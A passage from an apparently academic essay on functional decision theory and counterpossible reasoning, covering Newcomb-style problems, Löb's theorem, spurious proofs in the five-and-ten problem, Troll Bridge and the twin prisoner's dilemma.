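Philosophers of science have used models of this kind too. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, model how impossible changes to mathematics would affect the physical facts that mathematics helps to explain. For example, some cicadas emerge every 13 years, and one explanation is that 13 is prime, so predators with shorter cycles rarely coincide with them.

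*Counter Countermathematical Explanations* objects that changing whether 13 is prime is entirely different from changing whether someone throws a rock, partly because there is no clear way to make the first change without contradictions. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* argues that such a change alters the structure of the numbers, so the counterfactual is no longer about the natural numbers. The same objection applies to δ, since a function with a different output is a different function.

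Deleting an equation keeps contradictions from spreading, but the robot's verdict can depend on which equation it deletes. Suppose a second predictor looks up the value δ assigns to one-boxing, without running δ to the end, and forecasts one-boxing if that value is above $500,000. If the robot changes only δ's final output, the value stays at $9,900 and her forecast stays the same. If it changes the value instead, raising it to $12,000 makes δ output one-boxing but doesn't change her forecast, while raising it to $990,000 does both. Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to change all and only those things that subjunctively depend on the output, but the robot can't tell from this whether her forecast is one of them.

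Halpern (2025), in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, combines causal models with impossible situations, starting from what an agent doesn't know. Someone who sees a 200-digit number may consider it possible both that the number is prime and that it is not, although one of these conflicts with number theory. This approach fits a robot that is still calculating its output. Once the robot knows the output, ignorance can no longer be its reason for considering any other output.

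### Changing what the words mean

In 2006, astronomers changed the definition of "planet" so that Pluto no longer counted as one. Someone defending their decision might say that if Pluto were a planet, Ceres and Eris would be planets too. This is true if it means that a definition broad enough to include Pluto would also include them. The if-clause then changes the meaning of "planet" and leaves the solar system as it is. The claim would be false if it meant that a change in Pluto's orbit would have changed the orbits of Ceres and Eris.

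Kocurek and Jerzak argue that counterfactuals about impossible logics work the same way, and they are sympathetic to extending the idea to all counterpossibles. Impossible situations would then be possible ones under different descriptions. Formally, they evaluate a sentence at a pair of a situation and an interpretation of the words, and a counterfactual can change both.

Let δ* be the robot's program with the decimal point corrected. The table lists three pairs in which "δ outputs one-boxing" is true because "δ" names δ*.

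| What the robot runs | What the predictor has studied | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|
| δ* | δ* | Probably full |
| δ* | δ | Probably empty |
| δ | δ | Probably empty |

All three situations are possible. FDT's proponents need the one in the top row, and Kocurek and Jerzak let context determine which pairs are relevant.

On this approach, Kocurek and Jerzak accept that every counterpossible is trivially true if all words keep their actual meanings. So if "δ" keeps its meaning, FDT's formula has no consistent answer. If "δ" instead refers to a function that outputs the top row, the supposition is no longer about the function the robot actually runs, and the robot is imagining that it runs a different program, as it would on the de dicto reading.

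This also makes Counterfactual Robustness too easy to satisfy. In the top row, "I am still running δ" is true only because "δ" now names the program the robot would have had instead. If "δ" keeps its original, rigid meaning, the top row violates the principle.

### Whether the numbers are still probabilities

FDT's formula multiplies values by probabilities, but Schwarz doubts that the numbers an agent assigns under an impossible supposition are probabilities. Kolmogorov's standard axioms of probability imply that the probability of "not A" is 1 minus the probability of A, and that a statement is at least as probable as anything that entails it.

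Schwarz assumes that the agent remains certain of elementary mathematics, since otherwise it might not be sure whether 0 = 1. Let A be the statement that δ outputs one-boxing. A is false for the robot with the misplaced decimal point. Let T be the axioms of arithmetic together with the definition of δ.

1. P(A ‖ A) = 1, because whatever one supposes is certain on that supposition.
2. P(T ‖ A) = 1, because the robot remains certain of arithmetic and of what δ is.
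3. T entails not-A, because working out δ from its definition gives two-boxing.
4. P(not-A ‖ A) = 1, from lines 2 and 3, because not-A is at least as probable as T.
5. P(not-A ‖ A) = 1 − P(A ‖ A) = 0, from line 1.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. Kocurek gives a shorter version in which the agent supposes an explicit contradiction, "A and not A". The agent is then certain of both A and not-A, although their probabilities should add up to 1.

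His answer is that the word "not" has two meanings here. A theorist who describes an agent uses the classical "not", on which "not A" is true in a situation exactly when A is not true there. The agent may use "not" differently in its own thinking. For example, an intuitionist may doubt "A or not A", but a theorist can still describe her beliefs with ordinary probabilities. Kocurek writes ¬A for the agent's negation and −A for the theorist's. Applied to the robot, line 4 is about its own negation and line 5 is about the theorist's:

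P(¬A ‖ A) = 1 and P(−A ‖ A) = 0.

These are compatible. In every situation the robot considers, A and ¬A are both true, but −A is not true. The theorist can distribute probability over these situations in the usual way, with a total of 1.

This removes the inconsistency, but it does not guarantee that the robot can calculate an expected utility. If "the box is full" and "the box is not full", in the robot's sense of "not", can both be true in a situation, it is unclear what taking one box there is worth. The conflict must be limited to statements about δ and not extend to statements about the boxes, which Kocurek's answer allows but does not ensure. A robot that reasoned classically could derive anything from A and ¬A, so it would have to give up some rules of inference while keeping those it needs to infer the forecast from the output and the contents of the box from the forecast.

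The robot also has to do the theorist's part, since it adds up its own expected utilities. This seems manageable. Kocurek notes that a formal language can consistently combine the two sorts of connective, and he developed one in *Hyperlogic*. A programmer could likewise keep the robot's arithmetic separate from its reasoning about imagined situations.

The graph offers a simpler solution. Once the robot has deleted equation 1, what remains is an ordinary model with ordinary probabilities for the values of its variables. Schwarz could object that the robot still has beliefs outside the model that entail not-A, but the same is true of a robot that hasn't finished calculating. It can be certain of T and give A a probability of 0.3, although T entails not-A. Anyone who allows agents to be uncertain about mathematics has to accept that their probabilities will sometimes conflict with what their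 beliefs entail. The robot can still calculate an expected utility as long as the probabilities of the states of the box add up to 1.

Schwarz's objection is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, made in support of FDT, that a representation theorem by the philosopher James Joyce applies to it. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. Schwarz points out that Joyce assumes that when we suppose an act, our probabilities still obey the probability axioms and the act is certain. Kocurek's answer helps only with the first assumption. The second is still a problem because, if FDT recommended refusing to pay blackmailers, an agent who followed it would probably never be blackmailed, and so would probably never refuse.

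### Finding out what depends on an output

Whichever account the robot uses, it has to know what would change if δ had another output. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem of discovering such dependencies "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

One can test whether a fertiliser works by giving it to some plants and not to others. The robot can't run this kind of experiment on δ, because δ outputs two-boxing every time it faces the same problem. The robot could install other programs in other robots and see what the predictor puts in their boxes. This would be good evidence about what would happen if the robot ran a different program, which is what it supposes on the de dicto reading.

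The experiment supports the de re supposition only if everything that depends on δ would respond the same way to a change in one robot's program. That may be true in Newcomb's problem. But in Schwarz's case of the woman whose father followed FDT, giving her a different algorithm would not change what her father did, so an experiment on her would not reveal the relevant dependence of his action on δ.

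It is also unclear what else should change when we change δ's output. Soares and Fallenstein do not know how to treat algorithms that correlate with the agent's algorithm without referring to it, or agents who rely on an imperfect model of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's variable stands for FDT's output given one set of probabilities, graph and observations. A twin with slightly different beliefs therefore has a different variable, and the graph needs a further link between the two variables. A commenter in the forum discussion of *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that solving the problem of counterpossibles in the form the 2017 paper requires would yield only "Self-FDT", which reliably cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

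Schwarz asks whether the agent can hold fixed its outputs in other decision problems. If it can't, functional decision theory (FDT) will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

Kocurek suggests that we learn about counterpossibles by exploring other interpretations of our words. We look for pairs of a situation and an interpretation that make the if-clause true, and check whether they also make the then-clause true. For the robot, this gives a full box in the top row of the table and an empty box in the other rows. Kocurek concedes that only some interpretations are reasonable, that context determines which, and that "in a sense, the problem of counterpossible lingers".

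He also suggests that artificial agents could learn useful dependencies through training. He doubts that one ranking of situations or one graph works for every case, but standard machine learning might find the rankings or graphs that produce the most utility across a range of typical scenarios. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) takes a similar view. It treats supposing an impossible output as a conceptual tool and recommends whichever decision theory best maximises expected utility.

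For instance, engineers could build robots with different graphs and test them on Newcomb's problem. Robots whose graph has an arrow from their output to the forecast would take one box, while those without it would take both and earn far less on average. Training would therefore favour the arrow. In the smoking problem, an arrow from the output to the gene would make robots abstain without improving their health, so training would remove it. Training on both problems would select for graphs that agree with FDT rather than CDT or EDT.

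The result depends on what the engineers reward, however. In the transparent Newcomb problem, one-boxers earn more on average over all runs. If the engineers compare only robots that see a full box, two-boxers earn $1,000 more. Schwarz likewise thinks that whether FDT agents do better than others depends on how one measures success. Training can find a graph that scores well by a given measure, but it cannot show which measure is right.

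Training also compares robots that run different algorithms. If robots with a certain graph earn more, that is a reason to build robots with that graph, but it is not direct evidence that the forecast would have been different if δ itself had given a different output. An engineer who only wants robots that choose well may not mind this, but Kocurek says it would be more satisfactory to explain how agents should assess the probability of a counterpossible.

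*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explicitly encodes the possible functional relations between agents, whereas game theorists usually assume that if one agent changed its policy, the others would keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once can then be an equilibrium. But the paper's definition of an equilibrium assumes an already agreed method for evaluating what would happen if an agent behaved differently.

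People seem to use mathematical reasoning to judge some counterpossibles. In an experiment in *Counterpossibles in Science*, 86 biologists consistently judged one counterpossible about a well-known biological model true and another false. They explained their answers by the mathematical relationship they saw between the if-clause and the then-clause.

A robot that had the predictor's program could do something similar. If the program runs δ and fills the box when the result is one-boxing, the robot can replace the result and follow the remaining steps. This is harder when the program doesn't run δ as a separate step. Martín Soto argues, in a draft quoted by a commenter in the same forum discussion, that there is no principled way to single out the part of a computation that works out a particular fact. Another commenter replied that some part obviously works it out, but the robot would still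 have to find that part. It might avoid the search by trying to prove, from the two programs, what the predictor does if δ outputs one-boxing.

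## Agents that predict or prove their own choice

A robot that has read its source code can often work out what the code will output. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that standard probability theory requires this, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If a robot met this standard and knew its program, it would know its choice before making it. It would then have to compare its options while certain which one it will take, and the result would depend on what it means by "if I take the other one".

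### Conditioning on an act that will not happen

Suppose a follower of EDT can take either $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take the $1. The expected value of taking the $100 is then undefined, because conditioning on something with probability 0 means dividing by zero. In the version of EDT that Yudkowsky and Soares use, she leaves such acts out of the comparison, so she takes the $1 only because she was certain that she would. In Newcomb's problem, too, she takes whichever option she is certain she will take, whether that is one box or both. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn noted in 1977 that extreme enough beliefs about her own acts can make such an agent do anything.

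Defenders of EDT reply that nobody should be completely certain what she will do, since a cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her take the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares devised the cosmic ray problem to show that this reply does not help. An agent again chooses between $1 and $100, with a tiny probability that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

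If she almost always takes the $1, then she takes the $100 almost only when a ray has struck her. She expects to end up with $100 − $1,000 = −$900 given that she takes the $100, and with $1 given that she takes the $1. So she takes the $1, which keeps her belief about the rays accurate.

This happens only if she is almost certain that she is not disposed to take the $100. Let ε be the probability of a ray, and let x be her probability that she is disposed to take the $100. When both are small, the probability that a ray has struck her, given that she takes the $100, is about ε/(ε + x). The $1 looks better only if the expected hospital bill, $1,000 × ε/(ε + x), is more than $99, so x has to be less than about 9ε. If the probability of a ray is one in a million, x has to be less than about nine in a million. People are rarely that certain about their own choices, but a robot that has calculated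 its own output could be.

CDT and FDT avoid the problem. If someone told a follower of either theory that she only ever takes the $100 when a ray strikes her, she would take it anyway and show that the claim was false. This is because she supposes a different act (in CDT) or a different output of her decision procedure (in FDT) without changing the probability of a ray.

### The five-and-ten problem

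A robot that knows its own program can also evaluate its options by proving things about them. Proof-based decision procedures, which are versions of UDT, search for proofs of statements of the form "if I take option a, the payoff is u" and choose the option with the best payoff. They usually work in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express what programs output.

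This approach could solve a problem that FDT leaves open, how to find out what depends on the agent's output. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a proof-based agent does not need a graph or a method for recognising copies of itself. If the environment contains a copy, a proof about the payoff will cover its behaviour, however the copy is written. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, the agent can prove that cooperating yields 2 and betraying yields 1, so it cooperates.

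The five-and-ten problem shows what can go wrong. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its universe as two programs, which can refer to each other's text by quining:

- *The agent, A.* Spend a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if A outputs 5, then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If the search finds one with x greater than y, output 5. Otherwise, output 10.
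- *The universe, U.* If A outputs 10, output 10. If A outputs 5, output 5.

If A searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to fail and A to take the larger amount, $10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that for any statement P, if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA proves P. With □ for "PA proves", this is

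□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem says that PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself. This may be surprising, since we believe that whatever PA proves is true.

Let P be the statement "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0". The following argument can be carried out in PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. A's search then finds a proof of a statement of the right form with x greater than y, since P is such a statement, with x = 5 and y = 0.
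3. A therefore outputs 5.
4. U therefore outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
5. A does not output 10. The second half of P is therefore also true, because a conditional with a false if-clause counts as true.
6. So if PA proves P, then P is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. A finds a proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious, although it is valid and P is true. A takes the $5 because it can prove that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, and that conditional is true only because A takes the $5.

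Steps 2 and 3 use the agent's source code. Getting from "PA proves P" to "A outputs 5" requires knowing that A searches for proofs of this kind, searches for long enough, and outputs 5 when it finds one. (A real search has a limit, but a version of Löb's theorem covers proofs of limited length.) Step 4 uses only the universe's code. Without the agent's code, PA could still prove that outputting 10 gets $10, but not that A outputs 5.

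This agent treats its two options differently, since it outputs 5 if it finds a proof and 10 by default. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) reaches the same result for an agent that looks for a payoff for each option separately and takes the option with the higher payoff. Suppose PA proves that this agent takes the $5. Then PA also proves that it does not take the $10, and hence that "if it takes the $10, it gets $0". If the agent finds that proof before it finds the proof that the $10 pays $10, it takes the $5. So with that search order, if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent does take it. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent takes the $5.

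Here the agent must know the order in which it would find the proofs if they existed. Benson-Tilsen notes that the argument cannot work for every agent and both options, because PA could then prove that the same agent takes the $5 and also that it takes the $10. He concludes that this kind of self-knowledge seems dangerous.

An agent that checks shorter proofs before longer ones takes the $10, because the correct payoffs have very short proofs in such a simple universe. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the universe could be a more complicated program that provably does the same thing. Proofs of the correct payoffs would then be longer, while the spurious proof would hardly grow, so the agent would find the spurious one first. Making the agent unsure of its situation doesn't help much either, because an agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the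 same reasoning within that 95%.

Someone could also exploit the weakness deliberately. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that checks a proof supplied from outside and takes an action if the proof validly shows that action to be best. A malicious supplier can mislead the agent with a valid but spurious proof.

People have no trouble taking the $10, and a woman who knows that she will take it might say that she would have to be blind to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant consider such predictions absurd but harmless, because she still takes the better bill. The proof-based agent makes an equally absurd prediction about the $10, which stops it from taking that bill. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect intelligent machines to fail this way in practice. They use the problem to show how unclear the consequences of an action are, even for an agent that knows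 everything about its situation and only has to pick the larger amount of money.

### When every conditional about the other option is true

The derivation holds A's program fixed, so if A outputs 5, "A outputs 10" is mathematically impossible. Step 5 uses "if" as the material conditional, which is true whenever its if-clause is false. So when A outputs 5, "if A takes the $10, it gets $0" is true, but it would also be true with $10 or a million dollars in place of $0.

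Replacing the material conditional with a standard counterfactual would not help an agent that satisfies Counterfactual Robustness, because every claim about the payoff would again be true. The principle is therefore useful to an agent only with an account that makes "if δ output 10, the payoff would be $10" true and "if δ output 10, the payoff would be $0" false. An agent that rejects the principle can instead suppose that it had run a different program that outputs 10, and the standard accounts then give a payoff of $10.

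If every counterpossible is true, FDT's formula has no consistent answer. A proof-based agent still gets one because it acts on the first suitable proofs it finds, so its answer depends on how it searches for proofs as well as on the payoffs.

Taylor nevertheless considered accepting material conditionals. On this view, there are only the agent's actual actions and observations, and no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. While the agent deliberates, it does not know what it will do, so several actions are possible from its point of view. It can work out what must follow from each action and choose the one with the highest guaranteed expected utility. Once the agent knows what it did, all the conditionals about its other options are trivially true, but it no longer needs them.

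This way, the agent doesn't have to suppose anything impossible, and it can keep its program fixed. However, Taylor saw two problems. One agent can hardly judge another's choice, because the two know different things and so accept different conditionals. An agent may also become certain of its choice before making it, as in the five-and-ten problem, and the conditionals then stop being informative. She came to prefer her other proposal, on which an agent that acted differently would have had different source code. One reason was that a proof about what the actual code outputs then no longer determines what would follow from acting differently.

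### Making sure that the choice stays unproved

Vladimir Nesov proposed a way of blocking spurious proofs that became known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before looking for payoffs, the agent checks for each option whether PA proves that it will not take it. If it finds such a proof, it takes that option immediately. Assuming that PA proves only truths, no such proof can exist, since the agent would make its conclusion false, so the agent never has to act on the rule. But because the rule is in the agent's code, PA cannot prove that the agent won't take the $10, and so cannot use that to prove that the $10 is worth nothing. The agent finds the correct payoffs and takes the $10. Even an agent that knows its program exactly cannot prove what the program outputs until it has chosen.

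Searching in the right order has the same effect. In Soares and Fallenstein's procedure, the agent starts with the best possible payoff and takes the first option that provably achieves it. In the five-and-ten problem, it might first try to prove "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 10". Since outputting 5 gets $5, PA could prove this conditional only by proving that A does not output 5. But the agent would output 5 if it found a proof of the conditional, so there is no such proof. It then tries "if A outputs 10, then U outputs 10", finds a proof and takes the $10.

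Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a simple class of proof-based agents, starting with the best payoff for every option is the only search order that guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are. He is still not satisfied with the rule of playing chicken, because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule, or how to adapt it to agents that reason with probabilities.

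These methods protect an agent only when it evaluates its own options. Soares and Fallenstein apply their procedure to a different program, which always outputs Low. High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. PA proves that this program does not output Medium, and so also proves that if it outputs Medium, it gets 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it returns Medium as the program's best option. An engineer who used it to find out what her robot should have done could get the wrong answer.

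The agent could avoid all these difficulties by considering what would happen if other programs ran in its place. A program that just outputs 10 would get $10, and proving this involves no self-reference. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that this method would evaluate the options correctly in his setting, but he wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves. If an agent in a prisoner's dilemma against its twin imagines replacing only its own program, it will betray the twin, as CDT recommends.

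### Troll Bridge

The playing chicken rule makes it consistent with PA for the agent to take each option. But in the imagined cases where the agent takes an option it won't really take, it generally does so because it has "proved" that it won't and has followed the rule. Demski's Troll Bridge problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, relies on this side effect.

A traveller wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up with her on it if she crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. For an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), crossing for a bad reason can mean crossing when PA is inconsistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that crossing is a good idea. Mathematicians almost universally believe that PA is consistent, and if it is, the bridge is safe.

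In a simple version, the agent crosses if it finds a proof that crossing yields 10, and wades otherwise. The following argument can again be carried out in PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. It must have found a proof that crossing yields 10. PA can check that the search succeeded, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
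4. PA therefore proves that the agent gets both −10 and 10, so PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", then that statement is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10. If PA is consistent, the agent finds no proof that crossing yields 10, so it wades.

Demski objects to the agent's conclusion that the bridge would certainly blow up, because the agent is reasoning as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not object to the choice itself. Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe.

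In a second version, the agent weighs risks but still chooses wrongly. It gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves. Under its chicken rule, it takes any option to which it gives probability 0. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected utility, and wades if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so it would cross only because of the rule, and crossing would yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent wades. It would wade even if its loss from the explosion were only 0.000001, because it is certain of the explosion and so never weighs the small loss against the gain of 10.

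One commenter thought the reasoning sounds sane if put differently. In this version, an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up. Demski agreed that the reasoning is not obviously pathological, but compared the agent to a chess player considering an unusual move. The player should work out what the move leads to without assuming that she must have gone mad to make it. Otherwise, she might reject a good move only because it looks mad, and her habit of rejecting it would be the only reason it looks that way.

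Demski and Garrabrant consider agents that learn what each option leads to by occasionally trying it at random. This works only if the agent cannot predict when it will do so. One way to ensure this is to have the agent switch to a different option whenever it is too sure what it will do, which is close to playing chicken. However, the troll can treat a random crossing as another bad reason. According to Demski, an agent that keeps learning about logic might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. A simple learning program that does not reason about its own code could keep crossing if its initial estimate of the value of crossing was high enough.

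An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from trying actions at random. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. She might not foresee a single random theft, or might not think it worth punishing, so stealing could look profitable whenever the agent tries it at random, even though she would not hire an agent that steals routinely.

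### Trusting the shorter proof

Garrabrant suggested that proof length might distinguish real consequences from spurious ones. When "if X, then Y" has a short proof, and "if X, then not Y" has only a much longer proof or none, perhaps Y is what would happen if X were true. The idea is attractive because a spurious proof is often indirect, first showing that X is false and then that anything follows from X.

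*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case in which the shorter proof supports the wrong conditional. Option 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and option 2 pays 5. The agent takes option 1 only if it finds a proof that option 1 pays 10, and it can only find proofs up to length n. As with the bridge, PA proves that if the agent takes option 1, it gets 0. This proof is short, because its length grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. Any proof that option 1 pays 10 must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and take option 1. Such a proof exists, because PA can prove that the agent takes option 2 by tracing its run, and every conditional about taking option 1 then follows. By Garrabrant's test, option 1 would therefore pay 0, although it would pay 10 if PA is consistent.

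The post calls the faulty reasoning "causally backwards". The reasoning starts by assuming that the agent takes option 1 and infers that the proof search succeeded, although the search would have caused the agent to take it. Logic allows this inference, but to find out what would happen if the agent took option 1, we should follow only the effects of its choice and cut the links to the causes, as one does by deleting an equation in a causal model. According to the post, there is not yet a good way to do this in logic.

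Step 3 of the Troll Bridge argument uses the same backward inference. The follower of EDT in the cosmic ray problem also reasons this way when she infers from taking the $100 that a ray has struck her.

### FDT's reply for an agent that is almost certain

Yudkowsky and Soares's version of FDT cuts these links by intervening on a graph. They rely on this in their reply about the agent in Newcomb's problem who is almost certain that FDT outputs one-boxing. She is therefore 99% confident that the opaque box is full. If she kept this probability while considering both options, two-boxing would be worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, compared with $990,000 for one-boxing. Instead, she evaluates two-boxing by supposing that FDT outputs it, and on that supposition two-boxing is worth only $11,000.

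Yudkowsky and Soares compare supposing that an agent's decision procedure gives a different output to supposing that Fermat's last theorem is false, in which case we should expect elliptic curves to have different properties too. An agent who follows functional decision theory could be completely certain of her output and still get $11,000. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) would be dividing by zero, because she would have to condition on actions to which she assigns zero probability.

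The same method solves the five-and-ten problem. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 can still set its output to 10, follow the arrow to the payoff and find that it would get $10. It then takes the $10, so its certainty about taking the $5 cannot be self-fulfilling. In the cosmic ray problem, setting the output to "take the $100" leaves the probability of a ray at ε. The expected value of that output is (1 − ε) × $100 − ε × $999, compared with (1 − ε) × $1 − ε × $900 for "take the $1". When ε is tiny, taking the $100 is better by almost $99.

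The reply assumes that the agent can set aside any proof of its actual output while it imagines a different output. Some proponents of FDT hope to condition on the output instead of intervening on it, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that nobody has defined such conditional probabilities for false mathematical statements. An agent certain of its output would again have to condition on something with probability 0 to consider any other output.

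The reply works without Counterfactual Robustness. An agent that supposes it had been running a different program reaches the same verdict in Newcomb's problem. It can make this supposition while certain of what δ outputs, because the supposition is not about δ.

Even if the agent keeps its program fixed, the reply also assumes that the agent already has the right graph. At the troll's bridge, the graph would need an arrow from the agent's output to its crossing but none from its output to the consistency of PA. If the agent assigned a probability of 0.99 to PA being consistent, its expected utility on the supposition that its algorithm outputs "cross" would then be 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8, and it would cross. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the graph needs an arrow from the agent's output to the result of the predictor's copy of δ.

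The agent cannot use provability to decide which of these arrows to draw. An agent that has read its own source code can prove in PA both that if δ outputs two-boxing, then so does the copy, and that if the agent crosses the bridge, then PA is inconsistent. FDT's proponents want the agent to rely on the first conditional and disregard the second.

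## What the assumption changes in functional decision theory

FDT's proponents accept impossible suppositions for the sake of the theory's verdicts. They want an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem, to smoke in the smoking problem, to stay in Damascus in the Death in Damascus problem, and to cooperate with her twin in a prisoner's dilemma. If an agent could reach all four verdicts by supposing that she ran a different program, FDT would need neither Counterfactual Robustness nor an account of counterpossibles. Kocurek claims that the de dicto reading is arguably enough for the first three verdicts, but he does not discuss the twin case.

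### The argument against supposing a different function

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant of their theory that they call FDT′. Its followers ask, "What if I made my decisions using a different decision function?" A follower works out how well she would do with each function in a set in place of her own, and does what the best one would do. Her own function, d, carries out this search and is not in the set.

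Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in Newcomb's problem, an agent whose decision function is d does not avoid impossible suppositions by imagining that she runs some other function f. The predictor has forecast the output of d, so if she imagines only that she runs f, the forecast need not match what she does. To restore the match, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f. She then needs to know how a predictor would respond if d did something it cannot do, which is the kind of supposition she wanted to avoid.

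Whether this argument works depends on how the predictor made her forecast. Suppose she scanned the agent last week and modelled whatever function she found. If the agent had been running f then, she would have found f, and her forecast would have been about f. The agent can suppose all this without supposing that d has a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares's predictor seems to work this way, since she "builds an accurate model of the agent". Kocurek likewise assumes that the predictor has a reliable indicator of how the agent's algorithm behaves. With such a predictor, the de dicto reading yields one-boxing and the objection to FDT′ fails.

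But suppose the predictor has never seen the robot whose choice she forecasts. She downloaded δ from the manufacturer's website and ran it. If this robot had been running another program, she would still have downloaded δ and made the same forecast. Her forecast would change with the robot's choice only if δ itself had a different output, so here Yudkowsky and Soares are right. The distinction matters more for artificial agents than for people, because anyone with a copy of a robot's program can study it without examining the robot, while finding out how a person decides requires studying that person.

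### How much robustness cooperation needs

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents who reason the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Nobody examines either agent. The table gives one agent's payoffs, first in the utilities that Soares and Fallenstein use and then in the dollars that Yudkowsky and Soares use.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, or $1,000,000 | 0, or $0 |
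| Agent defects | 3, or $1,001,000 | 1, or $1,000 |

A follower of CDT assigns some probability p to her twin cooperating and holds it fixed whichever option she considers. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so she defects, and so does her twin. A follower of FDT considers each possible output of the function she shares with her twin. If it outputs "cooperate", they both get 2, and if it outputs "defect", they both get 1, so she cooperates.

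An agent who lets her program vary seems to lose this result. Her twin runs δ, and would still have run it if she had been running something else. To see how much of Counterfactual Robustness she needs, suppose that she makes the choice δ does not actually output. Let r be the probability, on that supposition, that she is still running δ. If she is, δ's output is different for her twin too, so the twin makes the same choice as she does. If she is running something else, her twin's choice stays as it actually is. Counterfactual Robustness sets r to 1, while Nolan's condition that possible situations are always closer than impossible ones sets it to 0. The calculations that follow are illustrations.

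Say δ outputs cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 2. Defecting is worth 1 if the twin changes with her and 3 if it does not, which comes to

r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3 = 3 − 2r.

Cooperation is better if 2 is greater than 3 − 2r, which means r must be above 1/2. If δ instead outputs defection, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth r × 2 + (1 − r) × 0 = 2r, so cooperation is again better if r is above 1/2.

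With the dollar payoffs, the same steps give a very different threshold. If δ outputs cooperation, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth

r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000.

Cooperation is better if r is above 0.001. If δ outputs defection, defecting is worth $1,000 and cooperating is worth r × $1,000,000, so the threshold is again 0.001.

In both versions, the threshold is the agent's gain from defecting, which is the same whatever her twin does, divided by her gain from her twin's cooperation. This is 1/2, or 0.5, in the version with utilities and $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.001, in the version with dollars. An agent who puts r at 0.05, because she thinks she would almost certainly have been running something else, would therefore defect in the utilities version but cooperate in the dollar version.

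The thresholds stay the same if she has not yet worked out what δ outputs. Let c be her probability that it outputs cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 2c + (1 − c) × 2r, and defecting is worth (1 − c) × 1 + c × (3 − 2r). Cooperating is therefore worth 2r − 1 more than defecting, whatever c is. When r is 0, the two values are 2c and 2c + 1, which are the causal theorist's figures with c in place of p. So an agent who varies her own program but holds her twin's fixed treats her twin as CDT would.

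### Predictors who work from a copy

The same test applies to a predictor who studied a downloaded copy of δ. Suppose δ outputs one-boxing. If the robot would still be running δ whichever option it took, one-boxing is worth the usual $990,000 and two-boxing the usual $11,000. If the robot would not be running δ when it two-boxed, the forecast stays favourable and two-boxing is worth $991,000. One-boxing is better if r, the probability that the robot would still be running δ whichever option it took, is above about 0.00102.

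Death in Damascus is much less forgiving. Soares and Levinstein suggest that Death may predict the agent by running a copy of her procedure. She values her life at $1,000, and fleeing costs $1. If δ outputs staying, then staying is worth $0, because Death is waiting in Damascus. Supposing that she flees, she loses $1 if Death's copy of δ changes too, and otherwise escapes with $999. Fleeing is therefore worth

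r × (−$1) + (1 − r) × $999 = $999 − r × $1,000.

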